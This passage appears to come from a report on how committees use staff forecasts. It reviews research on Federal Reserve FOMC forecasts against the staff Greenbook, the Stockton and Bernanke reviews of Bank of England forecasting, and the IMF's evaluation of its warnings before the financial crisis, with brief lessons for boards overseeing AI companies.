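In the period the Romers studied, members also wrote their own forecasts each February and July for a report to Congress, with the Greenbook in hand. At the meeting, the staff presented their forecast and a summary of the members' forecasts, and everyone discussed the outlook. Members then had about a week to revise. A member could therefore easily copy the staff's number, and could also use up to two weeks of newer data. Members also had more freedom than the staff in choosing assumptions about future interest rates. Since 2007, members have published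 forecasts four times a year.

Members plainly think they know things the staff do not. In a draft of the study, Romer and Romer (2007) quote Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, as writing that the regional Reserve Banks hear about orders and sales up to a month before official data appear. William McChesney Martin, chair in the 1950s and 1960s, often dismissed the staff's predictions and asked his business contacts about prices instead. Members spend a large part of each meeting taking turns describing how they see the economy.

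### What the Romers found

Romer and Romer used the forecasts that members made between July 1979 and July 2001, 68 for each variable. To get one committee forecast, they took the midpoint of the members' range after the usual removal of the three highest and three lowest figures. They then estimated

X = a + bS + cP + e

where X is what happened, S is the staff forecast, P is the policymakers' forecast, a is a constant and e is the part that neither forecast explains. The weights b and c are those that would have predicted the outcome best. If members had made full use of everything they knew, including the staff's number, then b would be 0 and c would be 1, because nobody holding P would gain anything by looking at S as well.

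| | Weight on staff (standard error) | Weight on committee (standard error) | Staff's mean squared error | Committee's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1.10 (0.39) | −0.10 (0.37) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 0.97 (0.38) | −0.03 (0.40) | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Growth | 0.25 (0.49) | 0.63 (0.52) | 2.10 | 1.99 |

For inflation and unemployment, the result is close to the opposite of what full use of information would produce. If we treat the committee's forecast as the staff's forecast plus an adjustment, c is the weight that adjustment should get. Suppose the staff predict inflation of 3% and the members predict 3.5%. The best guess would be 3.5% if c were 1 and 3% if c were 0. With the Romers' estimates, ignoring the small constant, it is 2.95%. On average, the members' adjustments did not improve the staff's forecasts of inflation and unemployment.

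The margins of error are wide, however. With a standard error of 0.37, the true weight on the committee's inflation forecast could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. That range rules out members' adjustments being fully right, but half of each adjustment might still have been worth keeping. When the Romers allowed for errors that differ in size between forecasts and persist from one to the next, the weight fell to −0.38, with a standard error of 0.25, which makes that less plausible. For growth, the two forecasts were so similar that the regression can hardly separate their contributions.

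The adjustments did little harm to accuracy. The square roots of the figures in the table give a typical miss on inflation of 0.94 percentage points for the committee and 0.84 for the staff. The Romers found this difference highly statistically significant, but it is only a tenth of a point. They could not tell which forecast was more accurate on unemployment or growth.

The members' record also improved. Up to July 1990, the weight on the committee's forecast was negative for all three variables. From February 1991 it was still slightly negative for inflation (−0.22), but it was 0.35 for unemployment and 1.74 for growth, which is clearly above zero. The Romers suggest that the committee may have gained from having more economists and professional forecasters among its members. Leaving out one poor forecast, which members made in July 1981 for the following year, moves the growth estimate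 strongly in their favour but barely changes the one for inflation.

### When members acted on their own forecast

A poor adjustment does harm only if someone acts on it, so the Romers also looked at interest rates. In earlier work, they had used the Fed's records to find the rate change the committee intended at each meeting, and had removed the part that the staff forecast would normally have led to. Economists call the remainder, the committee's departure from its usual response, a policy shock. For the years up to 1996, the Romers checked whether gaps between the committee's and the staff's forecasts predicted these shocks.

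There is some sign that the committee acted on its differences with the staff. When members expected inflation one percentage point higher than the staff did, the committee set rates about 0.3 points higher than usual. When they expected unemployment one point higher, it set rates 0.5 points lower. Both estimates are borderline statistically significant, and the forecast gaps for all three variables together explain 17% of the variation in the shocks. The gaps were usually between a fifth and a third of a point, so the typical effect on rates was around a tenth of a point.

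The Romers then read the transcripts of three meetings where the inflation gap was unusually large. In July 1979 several members said they were more pessimistic about inflation than the staff, and the committee kept policy tight even though it feared a recession. In February 1982 members also disagreed with the staff forecast, but they were mostly worried about a surge in the money supply. In February 1991 many members said the staff were too optimistic about growth, and so expected lower inflation. Greenspan, who had been talking to companies about their prices, thought the staff's inflation forecast was too high and favoured lower rates.

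The last of these cases is the plainest example of members overruling the staff and acting on their own view. The Romers acknowledge in a footnote that inflation in this case turned out closer to the members' forecast. The staff's forecast was closer in 1979 and 1982. Three meetings chosen for their large gaps cannot show how often members were right to disagree, but the average result clearly includes some good overrides as well as bad ones.

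The Romers concluded that the staff should present options with a forecast for each, and that the committee should accept the forecasts and choose among the options. Making deference a rule of procedure in this way is sensible only if the staff remain the better forecasters and members have nothing else to contribute to the assessment of the economy. Later research bears on both conditions.

### A forecast made out of another forecast

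Franses, McAleer and Legerstee (2008), in *Does the FOMC Have Expertise, and Can It Forecast?*, objected that the Romers had compared the staff's forecast with a committee forecast that already contained it. The correlation between the two forecasts is 0.99 for inflation, 0.99 for unemployment and 0.97 for growth. The weight of zero therefore applies only to the small part that members added. Someone who had only the committee's forecast would have done nearly as well as someone with the staff's, because most of it was the staff's.

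They also objected that if the committee's forecast is real expertise plus random error, as they assume, the error distorts the Romers' estimates. They first tried using data from the previous period to isolate the part of the forecast that the error does not affect. For inflation, this produced weights of 4.77 on the staff's forecast and −3.64 on the committee's, with standard errors above 2. A forecaster who applied these weights would cut her inflation forecast by more than three and a half points whenever the committee raised its forecast by one. The method probably leaves too little information to separate two such similar series.

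Franses and colleagues' other remedy was to rebuild the committee's forecast from things its members could have known: the staff forecast, both bodies' previous forecasts, and recent inflation, unemployment and growth. For all three variables, the items other than the staff forecast improved the prediction of the committee's forecast by more than chance would explain. They concluded that the committee has significant expertise. However, their test measures whether members depart from the staff forecast systematically, and those departures could be systematically wrong. When they used the rebuilt forecast to predict outcomes, the staff forecast still dominated for inflation, with a weight of 1.89 against −0.88 for the committee's, and neither forecast stood out for unemployment or growth. Overall, they judged the two forecasts to be very similar and "equally good or equally bad".

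They also reject the Romers' work on policy shocks, arguing that its equation follows from the forecasting equation only under implausible assumptions. This objection seems mistaken, because their derivation treats the shock as a surprise in inflation, unemployment or growth. The Romers' shock is a surprise in the interest rate, and its equation didn't need to follow from the forecasting equation.

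### Where the adjustments came from

*Do Central Banks' Forecasts Take Into Account Public Opinion and Views?*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper by Nunes, examines whether the White House's economic forecast or a quarterly survey of private forecasters could explain any systematic differences between the committee members' forecasts and the staff's. Nunes subtracted the staff forecast from each of these forecasts and from the committee's, then tested whether the gaps moved together.

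Policymakers' forecasts tended to differ from the staff's in the same direction as outside forecasts did. When the White House expected inflation to be one percentage point higher than the staff did, policymakers' forecasts were on average a quarter of a point higher than the staff's. The corresponding difference was about 0.3 points for growth and 0.4 for unemployment, and the results for private forecasters were similar. Someone who knew only whether private forecasters were above or below the staff could have predicted the direction of policymakers' adjustments about three times in four for inflation, and more often for unemployment. Individual policymakers' forecasts, which the Fed releases after ten years, show the same pattern.

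This could explain the poor inflation results. Over the years in which Nunes could compare them, the mean squared error for inflation was 0.76 for the staff, 0.93 for the committee and 1.26 for the White House. Members seem to have mixed the staff's forecast with the White House's worse one. They gave the White House's inflation forecast a weight of 0.25, when a weight of about zero would have minimised their errors. An outside forecast can thus make a committee's judgement worse, even at a modest weight. For growth, however, members gave private forecasters too little weight, 0.25 when the best weight was 0.42.

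Nunes does not claim that members copied these forecasts, since they may have shared the outsiders' views from the start. He also defends the weights they chose. Congress designed the committee to represent a range of views, and forecasting specialists often advise weighting several forecasts equally, because the one with the best record so far may have been lucky. The members' weights fell between equal weights and those that would have worked best in hindsight.

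### Forecasts that are not meant to be accurate

Ellison and Sargent (2012), in *A Defense of the FOMC*, offer a different defence. They suppose that the members worry that the staff's model of the economy is wrong and want a policy that would still work tolerably well if it were. The members' forecast therefore describes a worst-case scenario, and they choose an interest rate that could handle it. If so, they do not expect their forecast to come true, and comparing its accuracy with the staff's is the wrong test. Ellison and Sargent show that a simple model of such a committee can reproduce the Romers' findings, including the pattern of differences between the two forecasts.

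If they are right, the link between forecast gaps and interest rates is a sign that the committee was doing its job. Some of what members said in February 1991 fits this reading. Greenspan spoke of lowering rates "as insurance", and Edward Boehne, president of the Philadelphia Fed, said he would rather give the economy too much stimulus than too little. But in the same discussion Greenspan also said he thought the staff's inflation forecast was too high, which is an ordinary disagreement about what would happen.

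The average errors are also a slight problem for the theory. Between 1979 and 2001, members were more pessimistic than the staff about inflation, which they overestimated by an average of 0.38 points, compared with 0.25 for the staff. But the staff were more pessimistic about unemployment and growth. This does not refute Ellison and Sargent, because a worst case need not be worse in every respect. Nunes raises a harder problem, which is that the members' adjustments follow those of private forecasters, who set no interest rates and have no reason to publish a worst case. He thinks both explanations may be partly true.

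The defence shows that judging a committee's forecast requires knowing what the number is meant to represent. A board whose task is to prevent rare disasters could reasonably plan for something worse than it expects, but its forecasts would then score worse for accuracy. The board would have to say whether its number was what it expected or the worse case it was planning for, or nobody could tell caution from error.

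### Governors and Reserve Bank presidents

The midpoint of a range doesn't show which members made which forecasts. *Do FOMC forecasts add value to staff forecasts?* (Ellis and Liu, 2013) tests the governors' and presidents' forecasts separately against the staff's. The presidents' forecasts of growth and unemployment improved on the staff's, as did the governors' forecasts of inflation. These results are evidence against the idea that members have nothing to add, and they suggest that the Romers' method may have discarded some useful information.

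The presidents are the more interesting group for anyone designing an oversight board, because they bring analysis from their own economists as well as the Board's. They added value on growth and unemployment, as one would expect if a separate staff helps. But the comparison is not a clean test of separate staffs, because presidents also hear from local firms and banks, are chosen differently, and may simply have different views. The governors, who have no regional research staff, also added value on the variable where the presidents did not.

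Ellis and Liu found that Reserve Bank presidents tended to expect higher inflation, faster growth and lower unemployment than governors did. *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts* (Eichler and Lähner, 2018) found the same differences for inflation and unemployment in individual forecasts from 1992 to 2004. Presidents' forecasts also tend to follow unemployment in their own districts. This could reflect local knowledge, or presidents could be mistaking their own region for the whole country, which would make them an independent but biased source of evidence.

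### Bad times and unlikely outcomes

Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, report that policymakers have improved on the staff forecast in more recent years, and that they add more when economic conditions are unfavourable or uncertain. The economics blog Unassuming Economist (2018) quotes one explanation. Forecasters have long used judgement to adjust the output of formal models. This can introduce psychological biases, but it can also make up for a model's limitations, especially when events have no close precedent.

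That would be encouraging for a board that oversees AI companies, where few events have a close precedent. But the comparison is limited, because Fed members could draw on their experience of earlier recessions and check their judgement against new data every month. A committee that wanted to trust itself more in uncertain times would also have to recognise those times as they happened.

Members may also know things they never include in their numerical forecasts. Filippou, Mitchell and Nguyen (2023), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, used nearly forty years of meeting transcripts and the text of the staff's Greenbooks and Tealbooks. They used language-analysis software to measure how much each text discussed different parts of the economy and how optimistic or worried it sounded. They then turned these measures into forecasts and tested whether the members' words helped explain the whole distribution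 of outcomes, including the extremes, beyond what the staff's material explained.

The members' talk about risks did help explain extreme outcomes, especially for growth and unemployment. For inflation, the members' numbers and words both added information, but only after the researchers extracted a broader set of measures from the text. The inflation result deserves more caution because, with enough measures to choose from, some will fit past data by luck. Members also speak about a week after the staff finish writing, so part of what they add may come from that week's news.

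Even so, this finding has the most direct lesson for how a board should record its views. The Romers' test uses one midpoint for each variable, so it cannot detect when a member accepts the staff's central forecast but fears a crash. When the main concern is an unlikely disaster, a board that records only its agreement with the central estimate may be discarding its members' most useful views.

### Did the staff's advantage last?

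All of this takes the staff's forecasts as the standard to beat. In 2000, the Romers found that the staff's forecasts up to 1991 were much better than private ones. D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, added ten more years of data and compared both the staff and private forecasts with simple rules. The rules were that inflation would equal its average over the past four quarters and growth would equal its long-run average. The table gives the mean squared error of each year-ahead forecast divided by that of the simple rule, so a figure above 1 means the rule did better.

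| | 1974–1991 | 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, Fed staff | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Inflation, private forecasters | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| Growth, Fed staff | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Growth, private forecasters | 0.89 | 1.06 |

In the later period, the staff's forecasts of growth a year ahead were significantly less accurate than a long-run average. Their inflation forecasts still had a smaller error than the simple rule's, but the difference was no longer large enough to rule out chance. Inflation had become much steadier, and by these figures the staff's typical error a year ahead fell from about 1.6 points to 0.8, but the rule's error fell by more.

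D'Agostino and Whelan also repeated the earlier test of whether the staff knew anything that private forecasters did not. For inflation a year ahead, the weight on the staff forecast fell from 1.57 to 0.28, which is too small to tell apart from zero. For the current quarter, the staff kept their lead on inflation and growth. A large team that follows every monthly release is probably most useful for working out what is happening now. For the year ahead, part of the staff's earlier lead may have come from inside knowledge of what the Fed intended to do, an advantage that would have shrunk as the Fed became more open in the 1990s.

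An AI company's evaluators have an advantage over outsiders both because they have more access and because they do patient, detailed work. If the Fed's experience is a guide, only the advantage from access will shrink as outsiders gain the same access.

The change also affects how to interpret the Romers' results. The members' growth forecasts began to add value in the same decade that the staff's growth forecasts lost their value, and the regression cannot show whether the members improved or the staff got worse.

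Brookings' more recent comparison, *The Fed staff forecast vs. the median FOMC forecast*, finds little difference between the two across 142 pairs of forecasts covering 2007 to 2017. For the year ahead, the median member's forecast differed from the staff's by an average of 0.21 percentage points on growth, 0.12 on unemployment and 0.24 on inflation. The two forecasts were almost equally accurate, and their errors were highly correlated, so the committee and its staff tended to miss in the same direction.

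Members still did not simply copy the staff's forecast. Their median inflation forecast was above the staff's in 75% of cases and below it in only 1%. In December 2015, for instance, members expected inflation of 1.6% in the following year and the staff expected 1.2%, while actual inflation was 1.7%. According to the minutes for June 2023, members' forecast was again above the staff's, by 0.2 points. This consistent difference suggests that members have their own view of inflation, but it does not show how accurate that view is.

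### Accuracy, closeness and influence

Three claims about the Fed staff's forecast need separate evidence: that it is more accurate than policymakers' own forecasts, that policymakers stay close to it, and that it determines policy. People who cite the Fed as an example of a committee dominated by its staff often treat these as a single claim.

The evidence that the staff forecast more accurately than the committee is good for inflation between 1979 and 2001, and weak elsewhere. The two were about equally accurate on unemployment and growth over the same years, and on everything that Brookings examined between 2007 and 2017. The staff's lead over outside forecasters had also mostly gone by the 1990s, except for the current quarter. Greater accuracy is therefore a good reason for a committee member to defer to the staff on some subjects and in some decades, but not in all.

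The evidence that members stay close to the staff forecast is stronger. In the Romers' data, the gap between the committee's and the staff's inflation forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.28 points, less than a third of either forecast's typical error. Forecasters who read the same statistics will agree to some extent anyway, but a comparison with the White House suggests that the staff forecast did influence members. For growth, the standard deviation of the gap with the staff was 0.35 points for the committee and 0.8 for the White House. Some of that difference is probably because the White House finished its forecast earlier and had older data.

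The staff forecast's influence over policy is the hardest claim to establish. According to D'Agostino and Whelan, transcripts show that the Greenbook forecast regularly formed the basis for the committee's discussions. The Romers could also describe how interest rates usually responded to the staff forecast. But a rise in inflation would lead the staff to raise their forecast and the committee to raise rates, even if no member read the Greenbook. To isolate the forecast's influence, an economist would need cases where it changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as an arithmetic error that the staff corrected after the meeting. None of these studies has such cases. The Romers' work on policy shocks is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, since it suggests that members sometimes moved rates based on their own forecasts.

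### Why the Romers' result is not evidence of anchoring

The Romers' result shows that members erred by moving away from the staff's inflation and unemployment forecasts, not by anchoring on them. An anchored committee would adjust too little. If members moved only half as far from the staff forecast as their evidence justified, the best forecast would lie twice as far from the staff's number as theirs did, and the weight on the committee's forecast would be 2. The Romers found weights near zero for both variables, which means the best forecast was close to the staff's own.

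The estimates look like anchoring only for growth in the 1990s, where the weight is 1.74 on the committee's forecast and −0.81 on the staff's. Taken literally, these weights mean that members moved away from the staff forecast in the right direction but not far enough. However, the estimate is too imprecise to establish that the committee's weight is above 1, and a weight above 1 can also occur without anchoring. In the earlier example of seven members who each weigh the staff estimate correctly, the same regression would put a weight of about 4.4 on their average view.

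The results also do not rule out anchoring by the members. The regression uses the middle of the group's forecasts, so it could miss individuals who relied too much on the staff if others relied too little. Anchoring also would not have visibly hurt the members' accuracy in years when the staff's forecast was the best available. To detect it, a researcher would want to know what each member expected before reading the Greenbook, but the forecasts that members submitted to Congress all date from afterwards.

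## What do reviews of the Bank of England and the IMF show about working from one house forecast?

The Romers could compare the Federal Reserve's staff with its policymakers because the two groups wrote separate forecasts. At the Bank of England, staff and policymakers write one forecast together. The Bank's governing body, the Court, has commissioned several reviews of this process, including two that followed unusually large forecasting errors. Stockton (2012), *Review of the Monetary Policy Committee's Forecasting Capability*, examined it after the financial crisis, and Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, examined it after inflation in Britain had passed 10%. Stockton had led the Federal Reserve Board's research staff, and Bernanke, who is now a trustee at Anthropic, had chaired the Federal Reserve. Each spent weeks at the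 Bank and sat in on meetings where staff and policymakers worked on the forecast.

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), by contrast, staff write the analysis and a board discusses it. The IMF's own evaluators have studied why that analysis gave so little warning of the financial crisis.

### How the Bank built its forecast

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets British interest rates. Its nine members are the governor, three deputy governors, the chief economist and four outsiders whom the Chancellor appoints. Each has one vote and answers to Parliament for it. Four times a year the committee also publishes a three-year forecast of inflation, growth and unemployment. Bernanke describes how the forecasting process worked in the autumn of 2023.

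Work on the forecast began five to six weeks before publication, when the statistics office released its quarterly national accounts. Staff took the committee's previous forecast and updated it for the new data. At a "constraints meeting" they settled the figures for the current quarter and the next one, mostly from recent data and short-term models. The rest of the forecast had to fit those figures. They then worked out the later years, again by updating the old forecast with new information.

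Members formally joined the forecast process at the Benchmark Meeting, three to four weeks before their decision on interest rates. Staff presented a provisional forecast and its main assumptions, and members questioned them and asked for more analysis or small changes. A series of Key Issues Meetings then covered the topics that seemed likely to matter most for the outlook. About a week before the policy meeting, members discussed a near-final forecast at the draft meetings, and they signed it off before the final vote. They debated interest rates on a Friday and the following Tuesday, voted on the Wednesday, and published the decision and the forecast on the Thursday.

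During the process, members could add adjustments that did not come from a model, which the Bank calls judgements. For example, after inflation rose, members concluded that higher prices were affecting wages more strongly and for longer than the models predicted, so they changed the forecasts for both. Judgements from one round usually stayed in the forecast, and members added new ones in the next round. Meanwhile, the Bank's main economic model, COMPASS, had become so marginal that staff no longer used it to predict the effect of a change in interest rates. They mostly used it to combine the results of other models with people's judgements.

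### Why nobody fully owned it

People often describe the Bank of England's forecast as owned by the committee but led by the staff. In practice, it could be hard to find anyone who held the forecast as their own view.

The staff's benchmark was the committee's last forecast with the latest news added, as Stockton stressed, so it was not an independent estimate. The final version was supposed to be the members' "best collective judgement", a phrase the Bank has never precisely defined. In the meetings Stockton watched, the chair asked members twice whether they were comfortable with the draft, but did not ask for their own figures. Members who disagreed could vote against the interest rate decision and explain why in a speech, but they had no formal way to dissent from the forecast.

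Asking committee members whether they are comfortable with a forecast can produce a number that none of them believes. Suppose the draft forecast puts inflation in two years at 2%. Six members privately expect 2.4% and three expect 2.2%, but each would object only to a figure more than half a point from their own. All nine accept the draft, and the committee publishes a forecast lower than any member expects. Stockton thought the published forecast probably did reflect the centre of members' views, because he observed an able chair and active members, but he warned that the Bank might not always have both.

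The forecast's assumptions could move it further from what members believed. By convention, the committee assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, and that the government would do only what it had already announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore assumed that the furlough scheme, which supported the wages of workers sent home during the pandemic, was about to end, and so it forecast high unemployment. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, which it soon did. In August 2022 the Bank assumed that the government would not help households with their energy bills, though most people expected it to, and so it forecast high inflation and a long recession.

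Under these conventions, the committee did not have to announce its own future interest rates or guess what would be in the Chancellor's budget. But they could also leave the Bank with a projection that nobody believed, as Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* concluded from Bernanke's account.

Members also used the forecast both to decide on interest rates and to explain their decision to the public, and these two uses could conflict. Bernanke found that they tried to keep the forecast reasonably consistent with the policy they chose. Some former members and staff told Stockton that colleagues had argued for particular assumptions mainly because these would push the forecast towards the interest rate they wanted. Stockton did not see this himself, though people may behave better in front of a reviewer. If it does happen, the rates members already prefer partly shape the forecast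 that is supposed to help them choose a rate.

### How large were the errors?

Both reviewers compared the Bank's forecasts with the average of a panel of outside forecasters. The table gives the typical error a year ahead (the root mean squared error) in percentage points. The figures up to 2012 are Stockton's and the later ones are Bernanke's.

| | Inflation, Bank | Inflation, outsiders | Growth, Bank | Growth, outsiders |
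|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2007 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Mid-2007 to 2012 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 3.54 | 3.21 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 12.95 | 12.85 |
| Spring 2021 to late 2023 | 4.60 | 4.67 | 3.75 | 3.90 |

The Bank of England's forecasts were slightly less accurate than outsiders' during the financial crisis and about as accurate from 2015. Any faults in the Bank's process did not make them unusually inaccurate.

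The direction of the errors during the financial crisis is more worrying. The Bank overestimated growth by an average of 2.3 percentage points and outside forecasters by 1.6, while both underestimated inflation by about 1.2. At the start of both 2009 and 2010, the Bank predicted that inflation would be well below its 2% target in the following year. Outside forecasters expected it to be close to the target, and both times it turned out well above. Stockton found the Bank's explanations, such as rising oil prices and a weak pound, broadly persuasive. But the Bank had done too little detailed analysis for him to tell whether so many errors in the same direction came from bad luck, slow learning or a mistaken view of the economy.

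A second forecast adds little when its errors are nearly the same as the first's. Between 2015 and 2023, the correlation between the Bank's errors on inflation and those of outside forecasters was 0.97. At that correlation, averaging two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts lowers the mean squared error by only 1.5%, so including the outside forecast would have made the Bank's forecast barely more accurate.

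Growth in 2021 was an exception. For one quarter, the Bank overestimated annual growth by about ten percentage points and outside forecasters underestimated it by about ten, because they disagreed about how Britain would emerge from the pandemic. The average of the two forecasts would have been nearly right.

### Inertia and house views

Both reviewers thought that starting each round from the last forecast, a habit Bernanke calls incrementalism, made fundamental mistakes harder to notice. Suppose that after a lasting change in the economy, the evidence supports an inflation forecast 2 percentage points higher than the last one. If each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, the forecast is still 1.2 points too low after one round, 0.7 after two, and 0.3 after four, a year later.

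Staff could detect this from their own revisions. When a forecast uses all the evidence, nobody can predict which way the next revision will go. In the example, each revision goes in the same direction as the one before and is 60% as large.

Revising a forecast slowly is often sensible, because one quarter's data can mislead. The committee's slow revisions resemble anchoring on its own previous forecast, but a committee with good reason to trust that forecast would also revise it slowly, so the pattern alone doesn't show that members were making a mistake.

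Some former members told Stockton that they had struggled to get a serious hearing when they disagreed with a firmly held house view, for instance about how long a financial shock would depress spending. In the early 2000s the Bank had occasionally published a table showing how the forecast would change under some members' alternative assumptions, but by 2012 it had not done so for more than a decade. Several members thought they would need to disagree exceptionally strongly to ask for the table, and most thought speeches gave them enough chance to explain their differences.

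The staff were not well placed to provide the missing challenge. Members of the forecasting team had been on it for less than two years on average, because people got promoted by moving around the Bank. Many committee members had worked with forecasts for much longer. The chief economist hosted a "Challenges" meeting where staff could present alternative views, but it took place between forecasting rounds. Twelve years later, Bernanke found that staff in the areas that contribute to the forecast still averaged only about three years in their roles. He noted that senior forecasters at the Fed often have decades of experience in their subject.

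Stockton suggested several ways to challenge the house view. In one, an independent research organisation would arrange meetings between the committee and outside scholars once or twice a year. The organisation would choose topics it thought members ought to hear about, so that the people whose views were being challenged did not set the agenda. He doubted that any of his suggestions would have allowed the Bank to foresee the full force of the financial crisis, but thought they might have led people to ask questions about it sooner.

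Bernanke did not conclude that the Bank suffered from groupthink, in which a close group pays too little attention to differing views. He pointed to safeguards such as the four outside members and the public record of each member's vote, and proposed a test. Groupthink is probably not to blame if the Bank's errors came mostly from events it could not have predicted, such as jumps in global energy prices, but more attention to other viewpoints may be needed if it kept repeating errors it could have corrected. The test is useful, but a group that shares its blind spots with the rest of its profession could easily mistake a correctable error for an unpredictable event.

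### Relying less on one number

Bernanke recommended keeping the central forecast but relying on it less. He advised the Bank to give it less prominence in public, describe the outlook more in words, and warn clearly when the conventional assumptions differ from what members expect. He also recommended abolishing the fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as bands around the central forecast. Members adjusted the width and tilt of these bands with little supporting analysis, so the charts looked more precise than they were.

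His main remedy is to use alternative scenarios regularly, rerunning the forecast with one or more assumptions changed. Staff and members would choose the scenarios early in each round. One might show the effect of a sharp rise in energy prices, and another might show what would happen if the committee was wrong about how strongly interest rates affect spending.

Scenarios could also compare different interest rate policies, which a single forecast cannot do. If inflation is forecast to reach 3%, members know rates may be too low, but to choose between a quarter-point and a half-point rise, they need to see what each would probably do to inflation and unemployment.

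Rerunning an old forecast can reveal where its error came from. Suppose the Bank forecast inflation of 2% and the outcome was 6%. Staff rerun the forecast with the energy prices, taxes and interest rates that actually occurred, and it comes out at 4.5%, so wrong assumptions about these explain 2.5 points of the 4-point error. When staff also remove the members' judgements, the result falls to 3.9%, so the members had moved the forecast 0.6 points in the right direction. The remaining 1.5 points of error came from the models, the staff's judgements or other surprises. Bernanke wanted staff to study past errors routinely in this way, and to meet members to discuss whether a model or an assumption needed replacing.

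Little of this was new, since Stockton had also suggested publishing scenarios and studying errors more systematically. The Bank published two alternative forecasts in 2015, partly in response, but did not do so regularly. Some staff told Bernanke that scenarios took time they needed for the central forecast. Without better software and more people, the pressure to finish the next forecast would probably leave too little time for scenarios again.

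Many economists who follow the Bank closely gave the idea only qualified support, according to reactions collected in Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review*. Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics said that the number of possible scenarios is huge and that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan chart. Ben Nabarro of Citi worried that a range of scenarios would make it easier for members to avoid hard questions about strategy.

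David Aikman, one of the editors, raised a problem of accountability with scenarios. Outsiders can check a fan chart by counting how often the outcome lands in each band. Stockton did this for the Bank's one- and two-year-ahead forecasts and found that since 1999 about 40% of inflation outcomes had landed in the top fifth of the range the Bank thought possible. It is much less clear how to score a scenario that did not happen. Whoever chooses the scenarios also influences which dangers the committee thinks about, so members need to take a real part in choosing them.

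The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them. It argued that its old approach had worked well while shocks were small, because it could use the same forecast to guide its decision and explain it to the public. But it agreed that giving less weight to a central projection might work better in a less stable economy, and that scenarios could show disagreements among members more clearly.

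Some changes followed in 2025. In May, the Bank's Monetary Policy Report set out two scenarios beside the central projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. In November, the minutes began to include a short, named statement from each member, so readers could see differences that a collective forecast would have hidden. It will take longer to find out whether forecasts or decisions have improved. The Bank makes only four forecasts a year, and they cover overlapping periods, so a year or two of results could not reveal a modest gain in accuracy.

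### Who should own the forecast?

Bernanke did not recommend changing who owns the forecast. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) reports extensive discussion of this omission. Some economists want the staff to have their own forecast, and others want each member to publish one.

Many of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection supported a staff forecast. Jack Meaning of Barclays argued that the joint forecast was neither the best input to committee members' decisions nor the best way to communicate them, and that making the staff responsible for it would be the cleanest solution. DeAnne Julius, a former committee member, thought this would free members' time, make better use of their contacts outside the Bank and broaden their debates.

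Stockton had already argued in 2012 that the main advantage of a staff forecast would be to give members an independent assessment and, if a gap between that forecast and their own persisted, to make both sides re-examine the evidence. He also warned that the Bank would need more staff, that members would have to be willing to listen, and that the staff would have to challenge senior people and accept responsibility for being wrong. He added that a staff forecast could itself become slow to change.

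Other central banks' records show that having staff own the forecast does not guarantee accuracy. The European Central Bank publishes a forecast owned by its staff, and its typical error on inflation a year ahead was 4.99 percentage points between spring 2021 and late 2023, compared with the Bank of England's 4.60. At the Bank of Canada, staff give policymakers a complete forecast and the policymakers then publish their own. The Bank of Canada's error was 3.07 points, the smallest of the six central banks that Bernanke could compare. But these economies suffered different shocks, so the figures are weak evidence for or against either arrangement.

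Jumana Saleheen of Vanguard argued that members should reveal their own forecasts for inflation, growth and interest rates because they answer individually to Parliament and the public. Written figures would also prevent the problem in the earlier example, where nine people accepted a number lower than any of them expected. Stockton suggested collecting members' figures at the end of the discussion, so nobody would begin by defending a number. Members who could not produce a forecast could submit the agreed one. This is reasonable, but someone counting the forecasts might mistake those copies for independent support.

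Forecasts of interest rates are more contentious. Adrian Pagan of the University of Sydney warned that people in Australia had treated the central bank's suggested path as what would happen and made decisions based on it. Bernanke saw the same strength and danger in such forecasts, and added that the median of members' forecasts might not represent the committee's collective view. He left the idea for future discussion.

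The best argument for a joint forecast is that members discuss the economy together as they produce it. Several members told Bernanke that working on it with staff had prepared them well for the policy debate. Stockton saw members work hard to reach a common understanding of difficult questions, and he worried that asking for individual forecasts could damage this. He also thought that policymakers should generally own the forecast on which they base policy. A joint forecast gives the public one message and makes policymakers responsible for the view of the economy behind it.

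Changing who owns the forecast may matter less than these arguments imply. One economist who did not contribute to the collection told its editors that the recent jump in inflation had nothing to do with how the Bank presented forecasts, because the Bank's judgements about the economy would have driven its decisions in any format. That is a fair warning about presentation, but a separate staff forecast might have prompted debate about those judgements before the committee acted on them.

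### What the IMF's board could not see

At the IMF, staff assess the economies of member countries and the world, management approves the main reports, and an Executive Board representing the member countries discusses them. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which is separate from management, examined how well this process worked from 2004 to 2007. For *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), it studied the reports from those years and interviewed staff, board members and national officials.

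The evaluators found that the IMF had given few clear warnings before the financial crisis. Its reports were mostly optimistic and largely endorsed the financial practices of the United States and Britain, where much of the crisis would begin. Some reports mentioned risks that later materialised, but only in general terms, without estimates of their size, and alongside a reassuring overall outlook. The evaluators blamed groupthink among staff, a widespread belief that a large rich economy was unlikely to have a major financial crisis, and weak incentives to express contrary views. Hindsight made the warning signs easier for the evaluators to identify.

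Even a board member who read every paper carefully would have had trouble seeing the danger. Members could question a report's reasoning and draw on what their own governments knew, but they could not easily find out about disagreements that staff had settled or kept to themselves before the report reached the board. Many of their governments also shared the staff's optimism, so being separate from the staff did not give the board an independent view.

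The same office's *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019) found that the IMF had substantially improved its work on financial risks since the crisis, but that the quality was uneven. Better analysis would have helped the board of 2006, but it would not by itself make staff more willing to disagree with their superiors or ensure that board members heard about the disagreements.

### What happens when a committee shares the forecast

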